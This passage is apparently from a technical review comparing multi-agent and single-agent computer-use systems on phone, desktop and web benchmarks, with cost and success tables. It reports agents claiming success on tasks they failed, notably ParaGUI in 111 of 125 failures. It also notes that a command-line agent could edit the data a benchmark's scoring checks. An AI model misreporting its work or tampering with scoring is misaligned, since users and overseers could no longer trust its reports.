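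Code alone probably can't explain the phone results. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary coding agents a command line connected to the phone but no view of the screen. Claude Code, running on the slightly older Opus 4.7, fully completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld tasks and 51.9% of the MobileWorld tasks they used. These scores are close to those of Opus 4.8 working through the screen, although the Opus 4.8 scores include partial credit. They also found that 13 AndroidWorld tasks couldn't be done from the command line, such as copying details from a photographed receipt. An agent that can use both code and the screen can attempt more tasks than one limited to either.

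It is still unclear whether the two kinds of action need separate agents. In the closest test, researchers gave StateAct's main agent the screen controls and blocked the screen subagent. On OSWorld 2.0, the partial-credit score fell from 61.6% to 51.3%, and the number of fully completed tasks fell from 29 to 20. This is some evidence for separation, since the base model was the same and screen control was still available. Performance may have dropped because screenshots crowded the main agent's context, or because the agent clicked when it should have written code. An instruction to try code first might prevent the second problem without another agent. The researchers did not repeat this test on phones.

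StateAct did about as well with the smaller screen subagent on four of the five benchmarks. On OSWorld 2.0 it lost 18.4 points, a surprisingly large drop given that the main agent had called the screen subagent in only 28 tasks before the swap. If the swap had affected only those tasks, their average score would have had to fall by about 71 points. The weaker subagent probably affected other tasks too, perhaps because the main agent called it in more of them.

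The gain from letting agents run code could be smaller in everyday use than on phone benchmarks. In AndroidWorld, an agent with a command line may be able to directly edit the data that the scoring code inspects, but an ordinary phone blocks access to most apps' private data.

### A small model for routine taps

In Zhang's ScopeAct, a large model plans and a small one chooses each action. At the start of the kettle task, the large model might write the subgoal "search for the blue kettle; stop when its product page is open" and supply the exact words to type. Code lists the possible actions on each screen, such as "tap the search field" or "enter 'blue kettle'". The small model, GPT-6 Luna, picks one at a time and never composes text or coordinates itself. Once the product page is open, the large model reads the price, saves it in its notes and writes the next subgoal, including the message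 for Maria.

Zhang ran every system in the table on all 116 AndroidWorld tasks with three random seeds, again with GPT-6.1 Sol as the large model. The extended limits allow 30 minutes and 100 actions, and for these results Zhang corrected the scoring of five task types where it had rejected valid results. Results under the official limits, typically about 12 actions, use the original scoring. Costs and times are for the extended limits.

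| System | Success, extended limits | Success, official limits | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeAct | 96.3% | 81.0% | $0.104 | 98 s |
| Minitap's team | 92.8% | 77.6% | $0.542 | 230 s |
| M3A, a single agent | 88.8% | 79.3% | $0.627 | 235 s |
| ScopeAct without delegation | 79.9% | 72.4% | $0.600 | 146 s |

ScopeAct costs about a sixth as much as M3A. It is less certain that it succeeds more often, especially under the official limits, where it completed only about six more of the 348 runs. The large model's instructions also list pitfalls in particular apps, which may help ScopeAct on this benchmark in particular.

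Much of the 16-point drop in the last row of the table may come from a poor single-agent design rather than from removing delegation. In that version, the large model chose every action in one loop without subgoals, recovery from failures or a final review. M3A scored nine points higher with the same large model. The missing comparison is a single agent that has ScopeAct's action list and also plans, keeps notes and reviews its work.

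In another test, the large model filled both roles. Success was 96.8%, almost the same as when the small model, Luna, chose the actions, but the cost of choosing actions rose from $0.016 to $0.351 per task. Luna therefore makes the system cheaper but not more accurate. It also depends on the rest of the system, since it completed only 16.7% of tasks when it received the whole request as one subgoal and no text to type.

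The actions available to the system also affect its success rate, which fell to 77.6% when it had to tap individual keys instead of entering prepared text in one action. The gain from entering text in one action comes from the action itself, which a single agent could also use.

### Switching between models from step to step

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model works until it seems to need help, and then a large model takes over. The large model receives the same history and does the same job, so the system is closer to one agent that changes its base model than to a team with separate roles.

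Two small text classifiers decide when to involve the large model. One checks the most recent reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is stuck, in which case the large model chooses the next action. The other detects milestones, such as reaching the right page. At each milestone, a strong model compares the screenshots and actions since the previous milestone with the request. If the work is on course, the small model continues; otherwise the large model takes over.

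The table shows success and cost per task for four of the eight pairs of models. WebArena-Verified is a corrected version of WebArena.

| Benchmark and models | Small model alone | Large model alone | Switching | Steps by the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld: EvoCUA-8B and Kimi K2.5 | 43.3%, $0.022 | 60.1%, $0.132 | 58.2%, $0.051 | 40.5% |
| OSWorld: EvoCUA-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.3%, $0.022 | 58.1%, $0.881 | 55.4%, $0.224 | 39.4% |
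| WebArena-Verified: AgentTrek-32B and GPT-5.2 | 30.3%, $0.005 | 60.1%, $0.335 | 58.8%, $0.208 | 56.3% |
| WebArena-Verified: gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 mini | 37.6%, $0.001 | 55.0%, $0.053 | 51.3%, $0.027 | 69.4% |

Switching saves between about a third and three quarters of the large model's cost. All eight pairs scored 0.8 to 3.8 points below their large model alone. If the milestone checks added much accuracy of their own, some pairs should have beaten the large model, so the improvement over the small model seems to come from having the large model take many of the steps.

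Choosing a different single model can save more money than switching between two. On OSWorld, Kimi K2.5 alone cost less and had a higher success rate than EvoCUA-8B paired with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### When the small model must hand control back

A fast model can make a system worse if nothing corrects its choices. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested this in a customer-service agent that calls tools instead of operating a screen. Jev, a fast decision model, chose each action, and a larger model only filled in the details. Typical runs became faster, but fewer runs succeeded and the slowest ones took longer.

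ScopeAct therefore returns control to its large model in three situations:

- The small model reports that none of the listed actions will help.
- Code detects repeated screens, a lack of progress or a blocked target, or the small model has taken 12 actions without finishing the subgoal.
- The small model has finished all the planned subgoals, so the large model must check the result against the original request.

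The success rate fell from 96.3% to 60.3% when the first interruption ended the run, and to 74.4% without the final review. Turning off automatic interruptions lowered it only to 95.1%, because Luna usually requested help on its own. It made 296 requests in 348 runs, compared with 118 automatic interruptions.

Other small models may not signal that they need help. Qwen3.5-9B reported being unable to continue 0.02 times per task, compared with 0.85 for Luna. The success rate with Qwen was still 89.9% under the extended limits, far above Minitap's 10% with a weak model in the Cortex, but it fell to 57.8% under the official limits. On tasks that both versions solved, Qwen took 18.6 actions and Luna took 12.7.

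The timing of checks also matters. Wei and colleagues compared their classifiers with checks every three, five or seven steps. On WebArena-Verified, the classifiers gave 58.8% success at $0.21 per task, compared with 52.5% at $0.24 for the best fixed interval. Tasks there take only about ten steps, so a fixed check can easily come too early or too late.

Some actions are risky even when the small model seems confident. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Android agent that by default sends text entry, switches between apps and repeated failures to the large model. Before the agent taps a button such as "send" or "pay", a fast model checks whether the screenshot shows every value the request requires. If something is missing, the large model takes over. On everyday phone tasks, Coati's median time was 39% lower than when the large model handled every step, with comparable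 success. In the kettle task, the check before sending could stop a message that lacks the price, but it might still approve a message to the wrong Maria because the right name is on the screen.

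## Several workers on one task in parallel

A manager agent can also split a task among several identical workers that operate separate browsers or desktops at the same time. This should save time when the parts are independent. It might also reduce errors, because each worker has a shorter job and a shorter history. But the manager can make mistakes when it splits the task or combines the results.

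### Turning a request into a graph of subtasks

In one test by Koh and colleagues, the user wanted a table of paperback and hardcover prices for *A Tale of Two Cities* at different shops. The manager created four lookup subtasks, one each for Amazon, Barnes & Noble, Books-A-Million and ThriftBooks, and a final subtask to combine the prices. The subtasks form a directed acyclic graph, in which each subtask is a node and an arrow between two nodes means that one needs the other's result. The graph must not contain loops, because subtasks in a loop would wait for one another forever.

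No lookup depends on another's result, so four workers can start at once, but the table can be made only after all four finish. If the lookups took 4, 5, 6 and 9 minutes and the table took 1, a single agent would need 25 minutes and the team would need 10, plus the manager's thinking time. The graph can also change during the task. As prices came in, the manager added lookups at two more shops, Powell's and AbeBooks.

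The kettle task is mostly a chain, since an agent can't text Maria a price that it hasn't found yet. A second worker could only get the message ready. *Beyond Training* (2025) describes a phone agent that does this for a request involving two shopping apps. While the price searches run, it opens the chat and selects the text field, then pauses until the prices arrive. The total time is

total = max(time in shop A, time in shop B, time to prepare the message) + time to send it

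Suppose the work in shop A takes 80 seconds, preparing the message takes 20 and sending it takes 10. If one agent prepares the message while another works in the shop, the total falls from 110 seconds to 90. Adding a second shop that takes 60 seconds would raise the serial total to 170 seconds, but the parallel total would stay at 90.

### How Multi-Agent Computer Use runs the graph

In the system that Koh and colleagues built, the manager never operates a screen. It is a language model that receives the request, the current graph, and the workers' reports and latest screenshots. A run goes as follows:

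1. The manager writes the first graph, with a full instruction for each subtask.
2. Code starts a worker on every subtask whose inputs are ready, up to four at a time.
3. When a worker finishes, the manager reviews its work and can tell it to continue.
4. The manager chooses which new or changed files to keep, so that later workers can use them.
5. The manager may revise the graph by adding, removing, rewriting or cancelling subtasks. It has a budget of ten revisions per task.
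6. If there is room for another worker, the manager may start a second attempt at a subtask by a different method.
7. Once the remaining subtasks are complete, the manager combines the results into an answer.

Each worker has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with separate files, programs and browser tabs. Workers therefore can't move each other's mouse pointers or close each other's windows. The system can also copy a machine, so a retry can begin from the state before the failed attempt or continue from where that attempt stopped.

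The workers' results are harder to combine when each worker uses a separate machine. OSWorld's scoring code checks only one machine, so the manager has to choose the one closest to the finished result. If two workers each change a different setting, choosing one worker's machine loses the other worker's change, unless a later worker repeats it.

The manager's instructions discourage unnecessary splitting. A request for a cheap hotel should go to one worker on one booking site, while a request to compare headphones on Amazon and Best Buy justifies two workers. Many runs contain no parallel work. In one OSWorld task, a worker had to set a document in Times New Roman and found the font was missing. The manager then wrote a new subtask to install the font and apply it again.

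### Results with a strong manager and with an equal one

The workers and the single agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The researchers tried two managers, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B itself. The table gives success rates and median times per task. WebTailBench-v2 is a set of web tasks such as price comparisons and travel bookings.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Team, Qwen manager | Team, Opus manager |
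|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 369 | 43.8%, 26.6 min | 44.9%, 14.2 min | 48.5%, 21.4 min |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 52.2%, 18.5 min | 52.4%, 23.6 min | 55.6%, 33.6 min |
| WebTailBench-v2 | 609 | 20.8%, 39.0 min | 23.8%, 61.0 min | 29.5%, 55.2 min |
| Odysseys | 200 | 8.5%, 162.4 min | 32.0%, 116.3 min | 34.0%, 110.3 min |

The gain on Odysseys was 25.5 points with Opus as manager and 23.5 with Qwen. The corresponding gains were 8.7 and 3.0 points on WebTailBench-v2, 4.7 and 1.1 on OSWorld, and 3.4 and 0.2 on Online-Mind2Web.

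The results with Qwen as manager are the fairer test of dividing the work, because the team and the single agent then use the same base model. When Opus is the manager, it writes the instructions, reviews screenshots and decides what to retry. Opus is a much stronger model than Qwen, so some of the gain may come from its better decisions. Even with Qwen as manager, the budgets differ, because the team can run four workers at once and makes extra calls to the manager.

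On three of the four benchmarks, the gains with the Qwen manager are small enough to be due to chance, as are the gains with Opus on OSWorld and Online-Mind2Web, which amount to about 17 and 10 tasks. On Odysseys, however, the team completed 64 of the 200 tasks even with the Qwen manager, while the single agent completed 17. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gain is about 16 to 31 percentage points.

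Odysseys tasks can be split into more parts. Their first graphs averaged 6.0 nodes, compared with 2.1 to 2.3 on the other benchmarks, where many graphs probably contained just one worker's job and the final summary. On WebTailBench-v2, the team with Opus as manager improved most on price comparisons, which also suit parallel lookups, going from 3.7% to 33.9%.

But Opus may be more useful as a single agent than as a manager. In the original Odysseys tests, Opus 4.6 alone completed 44.5% of the tasks, while the team it managed completed 34.0%. Differences between the harnesses could explain part of this gap, and a lone Opus agent would probably cost more. Still, these results give no reason to prefer the team if a user can afford Opus for every step.

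The team was slower on Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench-v2. Most tasks on Online-Mind2Web are serial, so extra workers had little to do and the manager's calls added time. On Odysseys, parallel work saved more time than those calls added.

Opus cost an average of $0.21 per task on OSWorld, $0.38 on Online-Mind2Web, $0.46 on WebTailBench-v2 and $0.90 on Odysseys. These figures cover only the manager. The researchers ran the Qwen workers on their own graphics processors, and they reserved four times as much memory and as many processor cores for each team task as for a single-agent task.

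### Revising the graph, and adding workers

Koh and colleagues tested replanning on 36 OSWorld tasks, with Opus managing workers that ran on Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model. The success rate was 25.0% (9 tasks) without planning and 27.8% (10 tasks) with one graph written at the start and never revised. A replanning budget of five raised it to 47.2% (17 tasks), and a budget of ten raised it to 58.3% (21 tasks).

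Splitting the task in advance therefore led to one more completed task, and revising the graph led to 11 more. The second gain is probably real despite the small sample. However, it may come from Opus having another chance to correct a weak worker at each revision, rather than from parallel work, because OSWorld tasks offer little to split. Weaker managers helped the 4B workers less, with success rates reaching 33.3% under GPT-5.4-mini and 41.7% under Qwen3.6-27B.

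The 36-task sample may also exaggerate the benefit. With the 27B workers, the team scored 66.7% on these tasks and the single agent 47.2%, a gap of 19 points. On all 369 OSWorld tasks, the gap was less than 5 points.

The researchers tested parallelism separately by varying the number of simultaneous workers on the easy Odysseys tasks. Going from one worker to four raised success from 53.3% to 60.4% and cut the median time from 25.4 to 7.9 minutes. Judging by the published percentages, there were about 45 easy tasks, so the gain in success is only about three tasks. The times exclude the models' computing delays, so the speed-up is partly theoretical.

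In the main experiment, a single Qwen3.6-27B agent completed 22.2% of the easy tasks. A team with a manager and one worker at a time completed more than twice as many, apparently with the smaller 4B model, the default in these experiments. Most of the gain on easy tasks therefore doesn't seem to require simultaneous workers.

Retries alone might produce a similar gain, so the study also compared the team with up to eight separate attempts by a single agent. The attempts stopped as soon as the benchmark's scoring code reported success, an advantage that no real user would have. The team still solved more tasks for the same number of actions, up to 200 in total. Beyond that, both levelled off. This suggests that informed retries solve more tasks per action than blind ones. But the action count leaves out the manager's calls, and the single agent had no help from Opus.

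### ParaGUI and tasks designed for parallel work

Most benchmarks were not designed to include parallel work, so *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParaGUIBench, a set of 233 desktop and browser tasks. Most of these tasks have parts that agents can do at the same time. Examples include comparing offers from several online shops and marking the loss-making months in five spreadsheets.

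ParaGUI is a team with a planner running on GPT-5.4 and up to five workers running on Seed-1.8, a ByteDance model. Each worker has its own desktop, but they can all open a shared folder. In each round, the planner assigns a batch of subtasks, waits for every worker to finish and reads their written reports. It then assigns the next batch or gives an answer. The planner receives no screenshots. Each worker may take up to 25 steps per assignment, and all workers together may take up to 200 per task.

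A worker can't read the planner's notes or another worker's report, so the planner must put everything the worker needs into the instruction, including results from earlier rounds. Yu and colleagues call this self-contained dispatch. For example, instead of writing "use the cheapest shop from the last round", the planner has to give the shop's name and address.

Critical-path steps measure the length of a run by counting only the slowest worker's steps in each round. Suppose four workers look up prices in 8, 10, 12 and 14 steps, and then one worker enters them in a spreadsheet in 6. The critical path is 14 + 6 = 20 steps. The workers take 50 steps in total, so the degree of parallelism is 50 / 20 = 2.5. Critical-path steps exclude the planner's calls, so they are not the same as time or cost.

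| System | Success | Critical-path steps | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaGUI, five workers | 46.4% | 38.7 | 0.81 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 33.5% | 75.9 | 2.03 million |
| Seed-1.8 alone | 27.9% | 36.7 | 0.38 million |

ParaGUI beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best single agent tested, by 12.9 points with less than half the tokens. That lead is too large to be chance, but the comparison is between different models, Seed-1.8 and Sonnet. Sonnet also kept up to ten screenshots in its history, while Seed-1.8 kept three. In a smaller test, limiting Sonnet to three screenshots did not save tokens, because it then took more steps.

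ParaGUI scored 18.5 points higher than its worker model, Seed-1.8, did alone, and used about twice as many tokens. However, ParaGUI also included GPT-5.4, which the single Seed-1.8 agent lacked. Seed-1.8 also tended to stop early with a wrong answer. On failed tasks, it took an average of 36.6 steps, compared with 80.1 for Sonnet. Some of ParaGUI's advantage may therefore come from giving Seed-1.8 more work after it would have stopped.

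The effect of splitting the work depended on the type of task. On 29 shopping tasks that both ParaGUI and the lone Seed-1.8 solved, ParaGUI had a critical path about a quarter shorter than Seed-1.8's and used 12% more tokens. On 13 web searches that both solved, ParaGUI had a longer critical path and used more than four times as many tokens.

### Which parts of ParaGUI mattered

The researchers tested variations of ParaGUI on 51 of the tasks:

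| Version | Success | Critical-path steps | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.8 alone | 17.6% | 28.3 | 0.29 million |
| ParaGUI, one worker | 41.2% | 60.5 | 0.63 million |
| ParaGUI, three workers | 39.2% | 39.0 | 0.71 million |
| ParaGUI, five workers | 39.2% | 33.3 | 0.73 million |
| Five workers, Seed-1.8 as planner | 39.2% | 40.8 | 0.74 million |
| Five workers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as workers | 47.1% | 50.0 | 1.98 million |
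| Five workers, no self-contained dispatch | 27.5% | 30.6 | 0.55 million |

Seed-1.8 worked as well as GPT-5.4 as the planner. When Seed-1.8 filled every role, the team completed 20 tasks and the single agent completed 9, so a stronger planner can't explain that gain. But the team used two and a half times as many tokens. Using Sonnet for the workers raised the team's total to 24 tasks, compared with 18 for Sonnet alone, though differences of this size could be due to chance.

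The success rate barely changed with the number of workers. All three team sizes solved 18 tasks in common. The one-worker team solved three more that the larger teams missed, and each larger team solved two that the one-worker team missed. Adding workers mainly shortened the critical path. Extra branches gave the planner more chances to split a task badly, but they also helped with tasks too large for one worker to finish in 25 steps.

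Self-contained dispatch appears to help more. When it was replaced with simple orders to continue or finish, the team completed six fewer of the 51 tasks. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

ParaGUI's success rate also varied little with how the parts of a task depended on each other. It completed 45.7% of the 164 tasks with independent parts, 48.0% of the 50 in which some parts need earlier results, and 47.4% of the 19 that are entirely serial. The degree of parallelism in these groups was 2.19, 2.28 and 1.09, so the planner usually didn't split the serial tasks. The study gives no single-agent scores by group, so it doesn't show whether ParaGUI's lead was larger on the parallel tasks.

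When ParaGUI failed, it usually reported success. This happened in 111 of its 125 failures, and in the other 14 it gave up openly or used up its budget. The researchers read the 111 runs and assigned each a main cause:

- In 59, a worker made a mistake on a subtask that it could have done, such as misreading a value or clicking the wrong place.
- In 20, the planner split the task badly. In one case it told the worker at each shop to bookmark that shop's cheapest item and never compared the shops.
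- In 13, the workers' results were right but the planner combined them wrongly.
- In 19, a worker claimed success on a subtask that it had not solved.

The planner's mistakes account for 33 of the 111. Many of them come from dividing the work, since a single agent would not have to combine reports or split a shared document. The planner also has little chance to catch the workers' mistakes, because it receives their reports but not their screens.

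### Where the gains come from

Parallelism itself seems to save time more than it prevents errors. Moving from one worker to several changed the number of tasks completed by about three in one study and one in the other, in opposite directions. In both studies, a planner or manager with one worker at a time already achieved most of the improvement over a single agent.

A stronger manager explains much of the improvement on shorter tasks. On OSWorld, Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench-v2, well over half of the gain disappeared when Qwen was both the manager and the workers. On Odysseys and ParaGUIBench, teams with one base model in every role did as well or almost as well as teams with a stronger manager, so the stronger manager explains little of the improvement there.

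The remaining explanations are breaking up the task, starting workers with a clean history, and sending them back when the work is incomplete. Neither study fully separates their effects. The replanning experiment suggests that revisions and retries matter more than a good first plan, but it used short OSWorld tasks and a very strong manager. The first graph may matter more on Odysseys, where it already contained most of the final nodes. A single agent that kept a checklist, cleared its history after each part and retried unfinished parts might gain just as much.

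Parallel work can also be a poor use of money. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent on coding tasks with a main agent that typically started seven to ten helpers. At equal cost, the team did not beat the single agent on either benchmark. On 10 of 30 tasks, repeating the comparison reversed which one did better. Coding should be easier to divide than most work on apps and websites, because programmers can test each part of a program separately.

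### When workers change the same thing

Workers on separate machines can still conflict. If two workers log in to the same shopping account, they share its basket, because the basket is on the shop's server. The same applies to online documents, calendars and bank balances.

One common conflict is a lost update. For example, two workers open the same online shopping list. One adds a kettle and saves, then the other adds a toaster to its older copy and saves, which deletes the kettle. *S-Bus* (2026) calls this a structural race condition, in which two agents read the same version and both save changes without rereading it first.

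ParaGUI's planner gives workers different parts of a document to avoid conflicts, but nothing enforces the division. On the ten tasks that involve searching for facts and entering them in one shared document, ParaGUI and Sonnet alone each solved one, but ParaGUI's critical path was longer. Yu and colleagues found that workers sometimes overwrote each other's edits.

Workers can also interfere with each other without changing the same item. Suppose two workers each check that a gift card has $100 left, and each places a $70 order. Each order was within the balance when the worker checked, but together they exceed it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure between agents managing servers. One agent was replacing a faulty software version while another copied a service that still had it. The first agent had already listed what to fix, so it didn't fix the new copy.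 Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version.

Lyu and colleagues compared ways to prevent this, using ten pairs of office and server tasks chosen so that the two tasks in each pair would conflict. The agents used tools and commands instead of a screen. Each pair ran ten times per method.

- With no coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly.
- With locks, an agent reserves everything it reads or changes, and others must wait. This was much more accurate but only 4% faster than running the agents one after another, because they often blocked each other.
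- With abort-and-retry, an agent starts again if something it relied on has changed. This was 7% slower than running them one after another and used 83% more tokens.
- With notifications, the system tells an agent what has changed, and the agent repairs only the affected work. Accuracy was within five percentage points of running them one after another, and the work finished 1.4 times as fast.

The 13% figure shows that capable agents can fail together when each would have succeeded alone. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary tasks go wrong, since the researchers designed every pair to clash.

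Notifications would be hard to provide on ordinary websites, because the system must know what each agent has read and changed. The method also relies on undoing changes, which is impossible for a payment or an email, so CoAgent holds such actions back until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished.

Parallel retries are harmless when workers are only looking up a hotel price, but two workers trying to book the room could make two bookings. Restoring a virtual machine to its earlier state would not cancel either booking. A manager can avoid this by letting workers search in parallel and allowing only one to handle the basket and the payment.

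### Parallel work on phones

An ordinary phone shows one main app at a time, which makes parallel work harder than on a set of virtual desktops. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, describes software that avoids this limit by creating several virtual displays on one Android phone and assigning an app to each. Copies of the agent operate the apps at the same time, while the owner keeps using the real screen. In a demonstration, the copies searched for restaurants in several apps, and the system then summarised the results on a computer. The demonstration doesn't compare errors with those of an agent that opens the apps one by one.

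In *AOHP*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built virtual displays into a modified version of Android. Their design lets an agent search several shops in parallel but requires the user to confirm a purchase. On 30 phone tasks, the same agent averaged a completion score of 75.6% on their system and 54.4% on standard Android. The improvement may not be due to parallel work, which the researchers did not test separately, because the system also gave the agent simpler descriptions of the screen, direct access to files and a record of notifications.

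Microsoft's UFO³ divides a task into a changing graph of subtasks and spreads them over several devices, which can include Android phones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it in *UFO3* on 55 tasks, using a Windows desktop and four Linux machines but no phone. It finished 31% faster than a serial version. On average, only 1.72 subtasks ran at once, so much of the work was still done in sequence, even though the tasks were designed for several devices.

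A single phone agent can also use the time it spends waiting for its model. *MobileExplorer* (2026) describes an agent that tries out parts of the app while the model reasons about the current screen, then restores that screen and uses what it found in later decisions. While exploring, the agent has to avoid buttons whose effects it can't undo.

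## What is lost when agents pass on summaries

Parallel workers report to their planner in writing, and a planner that never receives the screen depends on what the executor writes down. With a short message, the agent reading it doesn't have to process a long history of screenshots, taps and reasoning, most of which no longer matters. But it can't use anything the message leaves out without checking the app again.

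Suppose the user wants the cheaper of two offers for a blue kettle. The first shop lists the kettle at $30 and, in small print, a $9 delivery fee. One agent writes "first shop: blue kettle, $30" in the progress note. Ten screens later, another agent finds the same kettle in a second shop for $34 with free delivery. It compares $30 with $34 and orders from the first shop, so the user pays $39 instead of $34.

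The second agent chose sensibly given the note. The first agent had no other offer to compare when it wrote the note, so it had little reason to treat the fee as important. A single agent with the whole history could have chosen correctly, but it might have overlooked a fee from ten screens earlier.

### Why a message cannot add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a mathematical case for the single agent. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M a message that another agent computes from C. By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory,

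I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; X) is the mutual information, or how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y.

In the kettle example, suppose the first shop is equally likely to charge $9 for delivery or deliver for free. The full history shows which offer is cheaper, so it carries one bit of information about the answer. The note reads "$30" in both cases, so it carries no information about the answer, and an agent with only the note and the second shop's price will be wrong half the time.

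The same argument applies to error rates. An agent that has C could write the message itself and then act as the reader would, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the reader's.

This assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. Tran and Kiela also require the single agent and the team to have the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The budget doesn't appear in the inequality, but if the budgets weren't equal, a team could do better just by thinking for longer.

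Real models use long contexts imperfectly, which weakens the argument. A message can't carry more information than the full context, but it can carry more than the model extracts from that context. An agent that reads only the first shop's page might record the fee, while a single agent with 40 screenshots misses it. The inequality also covers only information already in the context. Any agent, alone or in a team, can learn more by reopening the shop's page.

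### Teams and single agents with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require a chain of facts, such as the birthplace of a certain film's director. They used a set called FRAMES and the four-step questions from another, MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The single agent received the whole thinking budget for one call, while each of five team designs divided it among several agents:

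- In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, and each worker passes its result to the next.
- In the subtask team, workers answer separate parts at the same time.
- In the role team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the full question.
- In the debate team, two agents answer and then criticise each other's answers.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

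In the first four designs, a final agent combines the results. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models and both question sets.

| Thinking budget | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

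With only 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the teams can reason usefully. With 1,000, the single agent leads every team by at least three points. With 10,000, three of the teams almost catch up, but the sequential team, which relies most on passing results along, is still four points behind.

The budget was an upper limit, and the teams usually used more of it than the single agents did. On MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single DeepSeek agent used 724 tokens on average and answered 41.7% of questions correctly, while the ensemble used 3,267 and answered 33.0% correctly.

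Debate did better than the ordinary single agent in some tests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0% on MuSiQue, compared with 41.9% for the single agent. But telling the single agent to consider different interpretations of the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which closed most of the gap.

Some errors came from losing a correct answer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 23 of the 124 MuSiQue questions that only the single agent answered correctly, the right answer appeared in the sequential team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent lost answers this way too, in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

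The researchers also couldn't control Gemini's thinking budget precisely. Google treats the setting as a guide instead of a strict limit, and the reported token counts didn't match the visible reasoning. With a 10,000-token budget, the single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent had a reported count of 1,687 thinking tokens, but only about 359 tokens of reasoning were visible. The visible amount was almost the same with a 1,000-token budget. The sequential team displayed more reasoning than the single agent, for example about 693 tokens against 390 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A team can therefore think for longer than a single agent with the same budget setting.

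Tran and Kiela tested how imperfect context use affects single agents and teams by damaging the context given to Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue. When they masked 30% of the tokens, the single agent scored 23.4% and the sequential team 22.1%. When they masked 70%, the team led by 23.1% to 22.0%. The team also led at the highest level of random token replacement, but adding irrelevant sentences did not put it ahead. These results only modestly support using teams, because the lead under masking was about one point and real histories are rarely damaged this way.

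No agent in the study operated an app or website, used tools or received images. Working with screens could strengthen or weaken the case for passing on summaries, because a screenshot takes up much more context than one price copied from it but also contains details that may become important later.

### When a fresh context is worth the loss

A team should do better once the errors it avoids by keeping contexts short outnumber those it adds at handoffs. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a formula for this balance. Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each step adds 400, and a handoff note takes 300. With c tokens in its context, the agent gets a step right with probability

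e^(−g), where g = 0.002 + 0.000005c

These numbers are illustrative. Over ten steps, the values of g add up to 0.18 for a single agent, so it completes the task with probability e^(−0.18), or 83.5%. If a fresh agent takes over after five steps, its context is 1,700 tokens shorter at each remaining step, which lowers the total by 0.0425 (5 × 1,700 × 0.000005). The team then succeeds 85.4% of the time if the handoff itself ruins about 2% of tasks, but 82.9% of the time, slightly less often than the single agent, if it ruins about 5%.

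Anchan and Sen then measured both effects with one model on a real ledger task and used the results to predict when a team of agents working five steps each would start to outperform a single agent. They predicted a depth of 10 transactions. The team did outperform the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine points of the predictions. They didn't test depths below 20, so the exact crossover is uncertain. A single agent that condenses its own history might gain the same benefit, but it would also risk leaving something out.

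### Short notes in place of a full history

A bad summary can be worse than a long history, although Wang and colleagues argued for condensing the history when they designed Mobile-Agent-v2. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 55 OSWorld tasks while varying the software around them. They tested 126 configurations, which differed in how the model gave its actions, how much history it received, and how many screenshots it kept and at what resolution.

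One of the history settings replaced every earlier turn with a short description of the action, such as "Click the Save button". When the models received only the current screenshot, all eight had lower mean scores with these descriptions than with a full text history. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash lost the most, at 24.47 points, and Qwen3.5 397B lost the least, at 6.66. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, lost 11.45. These scores include partial credit, and each model attempted each task only once per configuration.

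A single agent both wrote and used the notes, so this is only indirect evidence about teams. The notes also described actions, not findings. In the kettle example, such a note would record that the agent opened the product page but omit the price and the fee. A team whose agents also record facts, as Mobile-Agent-v2's executor does, might lose much less. But an agent reading a teammate's note may know less about the work than the agent that did it, so a poor note could do more damage in a team.

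In one test with Qwen3.8 27B, keeping the last few turns in full and summarising only the earlier ones worked almost as well as keeping the full history, with mean scores of 64.7 and 65.7 respectively. Old screenshots often added little. When models had the full text history, going from five screenshots to ten changed their mean scores by between −0.94 and +1.88 points.

### When a team and a single agent use different software

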